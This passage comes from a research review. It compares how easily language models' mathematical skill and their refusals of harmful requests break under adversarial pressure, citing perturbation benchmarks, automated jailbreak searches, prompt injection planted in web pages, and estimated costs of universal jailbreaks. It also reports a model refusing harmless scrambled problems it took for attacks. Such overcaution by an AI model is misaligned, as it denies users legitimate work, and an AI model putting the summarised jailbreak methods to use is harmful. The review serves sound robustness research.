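*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by a team mostly at Apple, is the best-known test of this kind. It starts from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. The best models of the time solved about 95% of GSM8K's test questions, but the questions were public, so the models might have seen some of them in training.

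Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the test questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a range of values and added conditions, such as requiring a whole-number answer. In one template, Oliver picks $x$ kiwis on Friday, $y$ on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. The answer is always $3x+y$, so a model that understands one version should be able to solve them all. The researchers drew 50 versions of each template, for a total of 5,000 questions.

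The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers. The last two columns concern longer problems and irrelevant clauses.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
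| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered the strongest models' scores only a little. Of the 25 models tested, 21 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest this may be because some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did.

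They also divided the 5,000 questions into 50 sets, each with one version of every template. Gemma2-9b scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. They took this gap as a sign of fragile reasoning. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected that several of these findings were not statistically significant. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had an independent 79% chance of solving each of 100 questions, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the standard deviation of Gemma2-9b's scores was only 3.

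Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem solves every version of it, apart from the occasional slip, rather than having a 79% chance of solving it. This is a reasonable description of reliable skill, and by that standard the models were not reliable. But their argument doesn't show that the new versions were harder than the old ones.

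The averages also barely constrain the worst-case score. GPT-4o missed about 255 of the 5,000 questions. An attacker choosing among the 50 versions of each template could lower GPT-4o's score to anywhere between 94% and zero, depending on how these misses were spread over the templates.

### Clauses that matter and clauses that do not

Mirzadeh and colleagues made problems harder by adding clauses that do affect the answer. In one template, a phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 31 dollars. They then cut the price to 30 cents a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the cost to 24 dollars, and added a 25% discount on bills over 10 dollars, which lowers it to 18. Such additions more than halved Phi-3-mini's score but barely affected o1-preview's. They are not perturbations in the sense used here, because the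 model has to do more work to reach a different answer. A model that fails the altered problems may simply lack the skill to solve longer ones.

The more famous result concerns clauses that were meant to change nothing. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Small kiwis are still kiwis, so he has

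$$44+58+88=190.$$

Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones from Sunday's 88 and answered 185.

Every model in the study did worse with such clauses. Phi-3-mini solved 83.7% of the full GSM8K test but only 18.0% of the questions with an added clause, a widely quoted drop of more than 65 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching patterns from their training data instead of reasoning. For example, the models often treated any mention of a discount as an instruction to multiply.

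Some of the errors are hard to excuse. In one problem, the task is to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies whose current prices add up to 291 dollars. The problem also includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off and answered 261.90 dollars, the price he would have paid a year earlier.

### When an added clause changes the question

The kiwi question is less clear-cut because people usually mention things for a reason, and school problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need. A reader might guess that Oliver throws the small kiwis away, and answer 185. The better answer is still 190, since the question is only how many kiwis he has, but answering 185 isn't necessarily a failure of arithmetic or logic.

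A retest in March 2026 suggests that much of the collapse came from clauses of this sort. Apple had never released the original questions with irrelevant clauses, so the retesters had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 write new ones, of which 945 were usable. Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each judged whether the added clauses were irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. GPT-5.5 judged the clause irrelevant in only 117 of the 945 questions, although the retesters had told Opus to avoid ambiguous clauses.

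One clause that passed was about a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem about buying fewer. In one that failed, officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as worth two points instead of three, which is relevant to the player's point total.

The retesters gave the questions to GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the unfiltered questions, the drops closely matched the 2024 result. On the 117 filtered questions, scores fell by zero to two points, which was statistically indistinguishable from no drop. The retest used the version of GPT-4o that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* came out, so later improvements to the model cannot explain why its drop disappeared.

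A model that got 95% of the 117 clear questions right but matched the answer key on only 58% of the other 828 would score about 63% overall, as GPT-4o did in 2024. Almost all of the drop would come from questions where the answer key is disputable.

The retest has weaknesses of its own. Its new clauses may differ from Apple's, and nobody outside the original team can check whether they do. The two auditors agreed poorly, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions and Opus would have kept 36%, although the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. The 117 questions are also too few to detect a small effect. Even a model that answered all of them correctly could have a failure rate of about 2.5%.

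The auditors are language models too, so a clause that would mislead one model may also seem relevant to another, which would then label it ambiguous and remove it. GPT-5.5 removed a clause about an item's sale price last month on the grounds that either price might be valid. Most people would use the current price, as they would in Liam's problem. The filter may therefore have removed some fair questions that models find difficult, along with the unfair ones.

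Ambiguity also does little to explain the smaller models' failures. Mirzadeh and colleagues gave some models eight solved examples, each containing an irrelevant clause that the solution did not use. A solver who had only misjudged what the questioner wanted should have done better after seeing these. Llama3-8B did no better with them, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

Another study of the same 100 original problems, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026), found a similar divide between models. It added one or more irrelevant sentences to the problems and used a language model to check that the sentences were irrelevant and left the meaning intact. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.98 on the original problems and 0.97 with the added sentences, averaged with more weight on larger changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 0.94. GPT-4o-mini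 fell from 0.89 to 0.68, and even the mildest additions caused a marked drop. The smallest model, phi4-mini, was worse at the original problems but did no worse with the added sentences, so weaker models are not always easier to distract.

Golsefid's study also contains a less obvious example of an unfair question. Some problems had an impossible premise, and the right response was to point this out. Three of the four models did so for only 7–8% of these problems and otherwise calculated an answer. But their instructions were to return a final number, so a model that followed them literally would fail the test whether or not it had detected the impossibility.

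A change to a problem tests skill only if a competent reader would still give the answer in the key. This condition becomes harder to meet when someone searches for damaging changes. Suppose 5% of proposed changes accidentally alter what a problem means. A tester who makes one change to each problem will spoil 5% of them. An attacker who tries 20 changes on each problem has a 64% chance of spoiling it at least once. If the model correctly solves the spoiled version, its answer won't match the key, and the attacker will record a success.

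### Changes that a program can undo

One way to avoid disputes about meaning is to disguise the text of a problem without changing its content. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered the text of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for secondary school students, in 13 such ways. They used a program to confirm that they could recover the original problem exactly. They told the model how they had altered the text and asked it to restore the problem before solving it.

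Some of the changes replace words with other words and supply a small dictionary, so that "short" might stand for "long". Some reverse the order of the sentences, the words, or the letters in each word. Others interleave two problems, letter by letter in the hardest version, and only one of them has to be solved. The rest arrange the text in a grid, for example along a line that snakes back and forth. A person with pen and paper could undo any of these changes with some patience.

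OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% over the 13 changes, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. The five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, did much worse, with average losses as high as 54%. Nvidia's Nemotron-7B lost 53% and Qwen3-30B lost 47%. Some scores fell to zero, especially when a change broke words into separate letters. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words or large parts of words, so separated letters are much harder for them to process than ordinary text.

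Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to attempt the problems. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well it could have solved them, and refusing to answer is a different kind of failure from answering wrongly.

The averages hide some large differences. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text snaked horizontally through the grid but only 65% when it snaked vertically. An attacker who could choose between these layouts would lower its score to 65% or less, even though nobody had searched for a layout that was hard for Gemini. An attacker limited to 13 changes chosen in advance is still far weaker than KataGo's opponent.

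It is also debatable how much of this is a loss of mathematical skill, since a model that can't restore the text never gets to the mathematics. Some of the open-weight models wrote at length without making progress. Nemotron-7B, for example, averaged 27,000 tokens on problems written around the edge of a rectangle and solved none of them. Golikov and colleagues cut answers off at about 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, so many of Nemotron-7B's attempts probably hit the limit.

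To separate reading from reasoning, the researchers also gave models several unaltered problems in a row and scored only the last. The open-weight models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, all became less accurate, while the leading commercial models were less affected. In three of the open-weight models, the researchers measured how much weight each part of the text received during the last problem. In the middle and later layers, the earlier, irrelevant problems received 10% to 16.5% of the weight. This misplaced weight might explain the errors, but the researchers did not test whether preventing it would remove them.

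### Searching for the words that do most damage

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a study of DeepSeek's models, comes closer to a worst-case test. It adapts a method that other researchers developed to find jailbreaks. One language model proposes additions to a mathematics problem, the model under attack tries to solve the altered problem, and a third model compares its answer with the correct one. If the answer is right, the first model revises the addition and tries again. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI researchers also inserted adversarial text into arithmetic problems.

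Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are slow and expensive to attack this way. Rajeev and colleagues therefore ran the search on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model that answers without doing so, and then tried the successful attacks on DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model built from it. Of 2,000 problems, they set aside 382 that V3 got wrong without interference. The search, allowed up to 20 revisions per problem, made V3 fail on 574 of the remaining 1,618, or 35%.

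Some of these failures may have happened because V3 had repeated chances to make a mistake, not because of the added words. A model with a 2.2% chance of error on each try would fail at least once in 20 tries about 35% of the time, even if the additions had no effect. V3 had just failed 19% of the original problems, so a 2.2% error rate on the rest is plausible.

R1 was initially marked wrong on 114 of the 574 altered problems. People checked these by hand and found that about 60% had kept their original meaning, and that R1 was wrong on about 80% of those, or roughly 55 problems. The other 40% or so had changed in meaning, which confirms that a search often spoils questions, even when the attacking model receives feedback meant to prevent this. A determined attacker could probably find more than 55 genuine failures, because this search targeted V3 rather than R1.

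Rajeev and colleagues took three short additions from the successful attacks that could go at the end of any problem: advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a wrong answer. They tested these on 225 new problems. R1 normally gave a wrong answer 1.5% of the time. This rose to 4.5% with the additions, counting a problem as failed if any of the three led to a wrong answer. For a smaller model trained on R1's answers, the rate rose from about 2.8% to 8%.

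The paper's abstract describes the effect as an increase of more than 300%, but R1's error rate tripled, which is an increase of 200%, or three percentage points. Part of that rise may come from the method of counting, because if the chance of an error on a single try is 1.5%, three independent tries without any additions would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The misleading question is the most likely to have had a real effect on R1, since it doubled the error rate by itself. The fact about cats, which gives the paper its title, apparently made no difference to R1 in this test.

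The advice about saving money also has a familiar flaw. In one problem, Kim spends 25,000 dollars opening a store, has monthly expenses of 1,500 dollars, and recovers the cost in ten months. Each month she needs 2,500 dollars towards the cost and 1,500 for expenses, so her revenue is 4,000 dollars. With a reminder to save at least 20% of one's earnings at the end, V3 answered 4,625. That is the right answer if Kim sets aside 20% of her monthly profit and only the rest goes towards the cost of the store:

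$$\frac{2{,}500}{0.8}+1{,}500=4{,}625.$$

V3 evidently treated the reminder as part of the problem, much as other models did with the small kiwis. This reading is less natural than subtracting the kiwis, since the reminder isn't about Kim, but the arithmetic was sound. V3 failed more clearly when the cat fact was added to the end of a problem about coin flips. It gave the probability as 7/32 instead of 7/128, an error that no reading of the cat fact would justify.

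The additions also made the models write more. R1's answers became more than 1.5 times as long in 28% of cases, and o1's did in 26%. An attacker could use this to make a service slower and more expensive without causing any wrong answers.

### Answering easy questions every time

A model can also fail because it is inconsistent, without anyone trying to mislead it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that most people would find easy. Some are text only, and others ask about a picture, for example how many of the coffee mugs at the front are not steaming. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

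The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues credited a model with a family of problem variants only if it answered every variant correctly on every try, the same five averaged 86%, and the best scored 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved every time by 8 to 80 percentage points.

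Much of the decline for the best models comes from the stricter scoring. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are independent, would get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The 86% therefore doesn't show that the variants were much harder for these models than the original questions.

This isn't a worst-case score either, because the testers chose the variants in advance and didn't adapt them to each model. But they kept an original question only if at least one of five models available in the spring of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam overstates how often those models would fail at easy tasks in general. Later models had a smaller disadvantage because their own mistakes hadn't determined which questions were included.

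Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason longer helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols. This would be expected if a model has misread the picture, because careful reasoning about the wrong number of mugs still leads to the wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with AI's recent contributions to formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis, two of the hardest subjects in mathematics.

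### How much of the collapse remains

The claim that an irrelevant sentence makes leading models' mathematical reasoning collapse is no longer accurate. It may never have been accurate for GPT-4o, whose performance drop disappeared once the retesters removed the disputed clauses. The claim was better founded for the smaller models of 2024, which kept making the mistake after seeing how to avoid it. Some weaknesses of this kind have persisted, including GPT-4o-mini's performance drop and the open-weight models' trouble with scrambled text.

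The results also give some support to Bushnaq's expectation that better reasoners will catch more of their own mistakes, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed well despite changes that made smaller models fail. But the leading models may have done better for reasons other than self-correction, such as having trained on more text of unusual kinds or being better at restoring the scrambled problems.

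But the tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro involved no search like the one that exposed KataGo's weaknesses. The closest equivalent is the attack on DeepSeek V3, in which the attacker could revise each problem up to 20 times. The attack's 35% success rate is much higher than the small losses from the three fixed additions, but that figure includes some ordinary mistakes by V3 and probably some problems that the revisions spoiled. To measure the effect of the search itself, the testers would also have had to give V3 20 attempts at each unaltered problem and check by hand all 574 problems it failed.

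## Attacks of equal effort on skill and on refusals

The attack on DeepSeek V3 searched hard for failures of skill but did not test refusals. Most jailbreak searches test refusals but not skill. To compare how easily the two break, testers would have to attack both in one model, with the same attacker, the same budget and comparable freedom to change the input. People who think alignment is especially fragile expect a different result from those who hold the parity view, so the result would be much stronger evidence for one view over the other than another jailbreak would be.

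### What a matched test would measure

With $A$ for the average-case score and $W$ for the worst-case score, the useful quantity is how much more the attack lowers refusals than skill:

$$G=(A_{\text{refusal}}-W_{\text{refusal}})-(A_{\text{skill}}-W_{\text{skill}}).$$

A clearly positive $G$ would support Andréoletti, and a value near zero would support parity. A negative value would mean that refusals withstand attack better than skill does.

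In an invented example, a model solves 96% of ordinary mathematics problems and refuses 98% of undisguised harmful requests. An attacker with 25 tries at each lowers these scores to 84% and 58%. The losses are 0.12 for mathematics and 0.40 for refusals, so $G$ is 0.28.

As in the attack on DeepSeek V3, part of each loss may come from the number of tries alone. Suppose that 25 tries at the unaltered problems and requests would have lowered the scores to 90% in mathematics and 95% in refusals. The attacker's changes would then account for losses of 0.06 and 0.37, and the difference between the two losses would rise to 0.31.

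The test should also include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, because a model that refused everything would lose nothing under attack, and $G$ would not measure how useless it was.

### Why equal effort is hard to define

An equal number of tries isn't necessarily equal effort. People have published jailbreaks for years, and a language model used as the attacker has probably been trained on many of them. Its training data likely contains much less about making another model get a sum wrong. Its 25 tries at refusals therefore build on earlier work that has almost no equivalent for its 25 tries at mathematics. Testers could spend the same number of hours developing each attack, but that wouldn't remove the attacker's head start on refusals.

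The usual rules also help the two kinds of attacker in different ways. An attack on mathematics succeeds if the model gives any wrong number, whereas a jailbreak has to produce real help. But an attacker on refusals has more freedom to change the input. Testers could even out that freedom by letting both attackers add text around the problem or request without changing its wording. This would be fair but would exclude many of the jailbreaks people use.

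The difficulty of the problems also matters, because a slight disturbance may make a model fail a problem at the edge of its ability. The comparison would be fairest with problems that the model solves about as reliably as it refuses the harmful requests.

Testing many attack budgets would avoid some of these disputes. If attacks broke refusals more often in 10 tries than they broke mathematical skill in 1,000, no plausible way of counting effort would reverse the result. If the gap were much smaller, the result would depend on how effort was counted.

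### The closest existing study

OpenAI came closest to such a test in January 2025 with *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In this study, Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on several kinds of task. They plotted the attacks' success rate against the attacker's resources and the amount of computation the models used to reason before answering. The models had no special training against these attacks.

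In the mathematical tasks, the models added or multiplied two numbers or solved competition problems from the MATH dataset. Each prompt contained a marked passage that the model was told to ignore, and the attacker could write almost anything inside it. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

One attack used a prepared text of varying length. Longer texts worked better, but for any fixed length the success rate tended towards zero as the models thought for longer. In a second attack, a language model proposed a text, learned from the result and tried again, up to 25 times. In a third, the attacker had access to the model's internals and replaced words with optimized lists of numbers. More thinking helped the model resist this attack in nearly all the tasks, but an attacker who could insert enough of these lists still often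 succeeded at the highest level of thinking tested.

When the attacker wanted the model to output the right answer multiplied by seven, the attack at first succeeded more often as the model did more thinking. Zaremba and colleagues believe that with very little thinking, the model couldn't do what the attacker wanted, because it had to solve the problem before it could multiply the answer.

The mathematical tasks therefore test whether a model keeps to a simple rule about which text to ignore, so they measure something close to alignment rather than mathematical skill. A model that answers 150 because the passage told it to add one to 149 has done the original sum correctly but followed the wrong instructions.

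The browsing task has the same limitation. The model had to answer a factual question using a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output a particular word instead. The attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings as the model did more thinking.

The image task is a better test of skill, since the model only had to say what a picture showed. The altered pictures came from an earlier attack that other researchers had designed against different models. A version of o1 with vision classified roughly 90% of the unaltered pictures correctly. The attack succeeded 46% of the time, and the largest amount of thinking reported lowered this only to 39%. Even then, accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points, although nobody had adapted the attack to o1.

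To test refusals, the researchers used requests for help with misuse from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. The attacking language model could now write any text, and it consistently succeeded within a few tries, however long the target models thought. The prepared text succeeded much less often, under 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% on a set with simple rewording, where more thinking gave no clear protection.

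Refusals did benefit from thinking in other tests. Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 requests that violated OpenAI's policies, and scored each request by the average of the worst 10% of replies. This score is close to a worst-case score over a fixed list of attacks, and it improved almost steadily with more thinking.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much thinking it was doing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five thinking levels and 22.6 at the highest, and the three middle levels differed little. When the researchers retried attacks that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

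Longer thinking was not always a sign of safety. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model thought longest than in typical cases, apparently because it got stuck in unproductive loops. Some attacks also made the models, especially o1-mini, think less.

### Whether vague rules explain the difference

Zaremba and colleagues attribute the persistent failures on misuse requests to ambiguity. People often disagree about whether a reply breaks a policy on harmful content, whereas an arithmetic problem has one right answer. In one sample, the grader flagged a reply for describing common forms of plagiarism, though a guide for teachers might contain the same description.

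The grading made this worse because it compared the model's reply with the original harmful request, not with the attacker's new version. In one case, the attacker turned a request with a dangerous purpose into a neutral question about privacy technology. The grader could count an informative reply as a success for the attacker because it was relevant to the original request, even though the policy required the model to answer the neutral question.

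But the attacker could also write the whole prompt in the misuse requests, instead of one untrusted passage as in the mathematics. To separate the effect of this freedom from that of ambiguity, Zaremba and colleagues gave the attacker the same freedom in a test using clear-cut rules from OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave. The table shows how the results changed with more thinking.

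| What the attacker could write | Clear right response | Disputable right response |
|---|---|---|
| Text in one passage or web page | Attacks fell towards zero in most settings | Not tested |
| Any prompt | Attacks became less successful | The adaptive attack kept succeeding |

The result for clear rules supports the researchers' explanation, because it suggests that free choice of prompt was not enough to cancel the benefit of thinking. But the rules came from an internal test and may have differed from the misuse policies in other ways, such as how much training the models had received on each.

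Ambiguity also can't explain every jailbreak in the study. The human testers aimed at specific policies, expert judges assessed the replies, and the researchers reviewed the successful attacks for severity. More thinking made real violations harder to obtain, but the testers still succeeded at every level of thinking.

The results only weakly support the view that alignment has a special weakness. Andréoletti's argument concerns flagrant requests, such as those for a nerve agent, and many of the misuse requests were much less clear. A model that answers a borderline question may have interpreted the policy differently from the grader. GPT-4o's apparent collapse on mathematics problems disappeared once retesters removed the disputed ones, and some of the failures on misuse requests might also disappear if the borderline requests were removed.

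Someone who thinks alignment is special could reply that alignment is inherently vague. Arithmetic has exact answers, while whether a request is harmful can depend on who is asking and why. If developers can never write rules as precise as arithmetic, attackers will always have room to argue. That would be a lasting difference between refusing and adding, but it would exist because the rule is hard to state, not because models fail to apply a clear rule to new inputs.

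It would help to attack a skill whose standard of success is as vague as that of refusals, such as marking essays. If thinking protected arithmetic but not essay marking, the vague standard would be the likely cause. If it protected both but not refusals, the case for a weakness specific to refusals would be much stronger.

### Size helps refusals more steadily than other tasks

Larger models might resist attacks better even without more time to think. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used the same kinds of automated attack on refusals and on several classification tasks, including detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive and comparing the lengths of two words. The attacks added a short string of text to the input. The researchers checked samples to make sure this didn't change the right answer, or designed the task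 so that it couldn't.

The benefits of size varied by task. In the Pythia family, which ran from 7.6 million to nearly 12 billion parameters, the attack on film reviews succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was easier to attack than another about 50 times smaller. Size made no apparent difference on the task of comparing word lengths.

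Refusals improved more consistently with model size. Among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each larger model resisted the attack better. Unlike the classifiers, these models had received safety training. Howe and colleagues suspect that this explains the more consistent improvement, because larger models can learn from such training with fewer examples.

These results don't give a value for $G$. Howe and colleagues used attacks of different strengths for different tasks so that success rates would not all end up near 0% or 100%. Their results can be used to compare how model size affects each task, but not how fragile the tasks are under equal attack.

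They also counted attacks only on examples that the model had handled correctly beforehand. Their success rate is therefore

$$r=\frac{A-W}{A},$$

if the attack never repairs an existing mistake. The smallest Qwen2.5 model refused 55.6% of harmful requests before the attack, and the largest refused 98.1%. If an attack defeated half of those refusals in each model, $r$ would be 0.5 for both, but the losses $A-W$ would be 0.28 and 0.49. When skill and refusal start from different levels, a matched test should report $r$ as well as the plain losses.

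Training against attacks helped at every model size. On several of the classification tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models kept more of this protection when the added text appeared in a slightly different place, but no model reliably kept it when the text appeared somewhere very different, much as the Go defences failed against new forms of the ring attack.

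Attackers still had the advantage at every model size studied as both sides spent more computation. When the defender doubled the computation spent on this training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues.

### When thinking does not help

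McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) asked in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* why thinking had protected o1 so poorly against altered images. They proposed that extra computation helps only when the parts of the attacked input resemble the model's training data.

They tested three related models that had received different amounts of training on attacked images. Each model was shown the pictures that had fooled o1 and had to choose the right label from 30, either immediately or after reasoning in writing. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

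| Training on attacked images | Unaltered, immediate | Unaltered, with reasoning | Attacked, immediate | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| Some | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Extensive | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

Reasoning raised the score of the model without this training more on unaltered pictures than on attacked ones, so its loss from the attack grew from 31.5 to 37.5 points. The extensively trained model lost nothing from the attack, but it did worse than the untrained one on unaltered pictures, and a stronger attack designed for it could still mislead it.

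Greater size did not make up for the lack of this training. A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, choosing from 1,000 labels after reasoning, scored 67.5% on the unaltered pictures and 18.0% on the attacked ones, a loss of almost 50 percentage points on a task with no policy to interpret. At least for images, attacks can make skill fail as badly as refusals do in many jailbreak tests.

If the same explanation applies to refusals, thinking should help a model reject a disguised request only when its safety training covered something similar. McDonald and colleagues didn't test this on text. The explanation would fit the failures that Wei and colleagues attributed to narrow safety training, and those of Yong and Bach's models, whose reasoning produced excuses for complying.

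### The strength of the attacker

The attacker's ability can matter as much as the number of tries. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model in each pair trying to jailbreak the other. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured the models' general capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

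More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. Success fell sharply once the target's capability exceeded the attacker's. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,\delta,$$

where $p$ is the attack's success rate and $\delta$ is the attacker's lead in capability. The constant $a$ describes how easily an equally capable attacker succeeds, and $b$ describes how much each further gain in capability helps.

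Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected for their capability. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a sign that heavy safety training can protect a model for longer. Newer models may also have received better safety training, so the general trend isn't proof that capability itself made them harder to jailbreak.

The study covers only refusals, but the same pairs of models could attack each other's ability to do mathematics. Testers could then compare $a$ and $b$ for wrong answers with $a$ and $b$ for harmful answers. Bushnaq expects the gap between skill and alignment to widen as models become more capable. Panfilov and colleagues' results don't rule this out, because skill might become harder to break faster than refusals do.

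### Training good behaviour to last

Developers can also try to reduce the loss under pressure directly. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, which OpenAI published in June 2026. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, caution about serious risks and openness to correction. They then compared the resulting model with one that received the same amount of training without these conversations.

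Both models then answered questions from five health and mental-health evaluations, with and without a prompt telling them to adopt a certain character. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Character in the prompt | Ordinary training | Training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Giver of disallowed mental-health replies | 0.184 | 0.423 |
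| Helpful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical prompt lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.251 and the specially trained model's by 0.119, a difference of 0.132 (95% confidence interval 0.052 to 0.212). The helpful prompt improved both models' scores by about the same amount, so the special training had not simply made the model ignore instructions about its character.

These prompts were fixed, and Jagadeesh and colleagues say the training still needs testing against stronger attacks. The scores also reflect both alignment and skill, since a good medical answer requires accurate knowledge as well as the intention to help.

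The specially trained model also became more cautious, refusing 2.7% of everyday requests compared with 1.5% for the ordinary model. The added caution didn't account for all of its improvement, because it also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused. But a matched test still needs to include harmless requests, so that researchers can measure any increase in caution.

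In another experiment, the researchers trained models to give bad medical advice. On a set of general alignment questions, the model with beneficial training then scored 0.07 lower than before, while a comparison model scored 0.46 lower. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the drops were much closer, at 0.31 and 0.35. The comparison model had not been through this stage of reinforcement learning, so the beneficial conversations may not explain all of the difference between the models.

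Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested skill in science, competition mathematics and programming, and the special training did not reduce it in any of the three. But they ran those tests without hostile prompts. Their results show that training can reduce the loss of good behaviour under one kind of pressure, but not whether the same pressure would have reduced skill more or less than good behaviour.

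### What it now takes to break safeguards

The best-protected models have become much harder to jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) says the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, had risen from minutes to several hours. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

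The Star's news story *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that the institute's testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

The effort needed to break a model's refusals depends heavily on the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's attack team, breaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. A matched test on that model could therefore give very different values of $G$ depending on which refusals it included.

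The differences between companies are also large. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) compared four models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under 300 dollars each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated 14,000 dollars.

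AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that someone found a universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This needn't contradict *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, since that jailbreak may have cost more or used a method that FAR.AI didn't try. These prices are also for older models; OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* in November 2026.

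All these figures measure the safeguards of a whole product, which may include filters outside the model. If an attacker spent most of the 14,000 dollars getting past a filter, the price would be weak evidence of how well the model itself had learned to refuse.

### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies reports what it would cost to make the same models fail at tasks they normally do well. If a $14,000 search found a reliable way to make GPT-5.6 Sol fail easy mathematics problems, its refusals would look no weaker than its mathematics. If the same search caused only occasional errors, its skill would look at least as robust as its best-protected refusals, and far more robust than the refusals that attackers break within minutes.

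They also don't test Bushnaq's prediction that letting a model check its work after an attack would restore its skill more than its refusals.

OpenAI's beneficial-behaviour study would be fairly easy to extend, since the researchers already had two models and a set of mathematics problems. But telling a model to play a bad mathematician would repeat the weakness of the o1 experiment. The testers would need a way to check whether the model was still trying to get the answer right.

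## Whether an attacked system loses its skill or its aim

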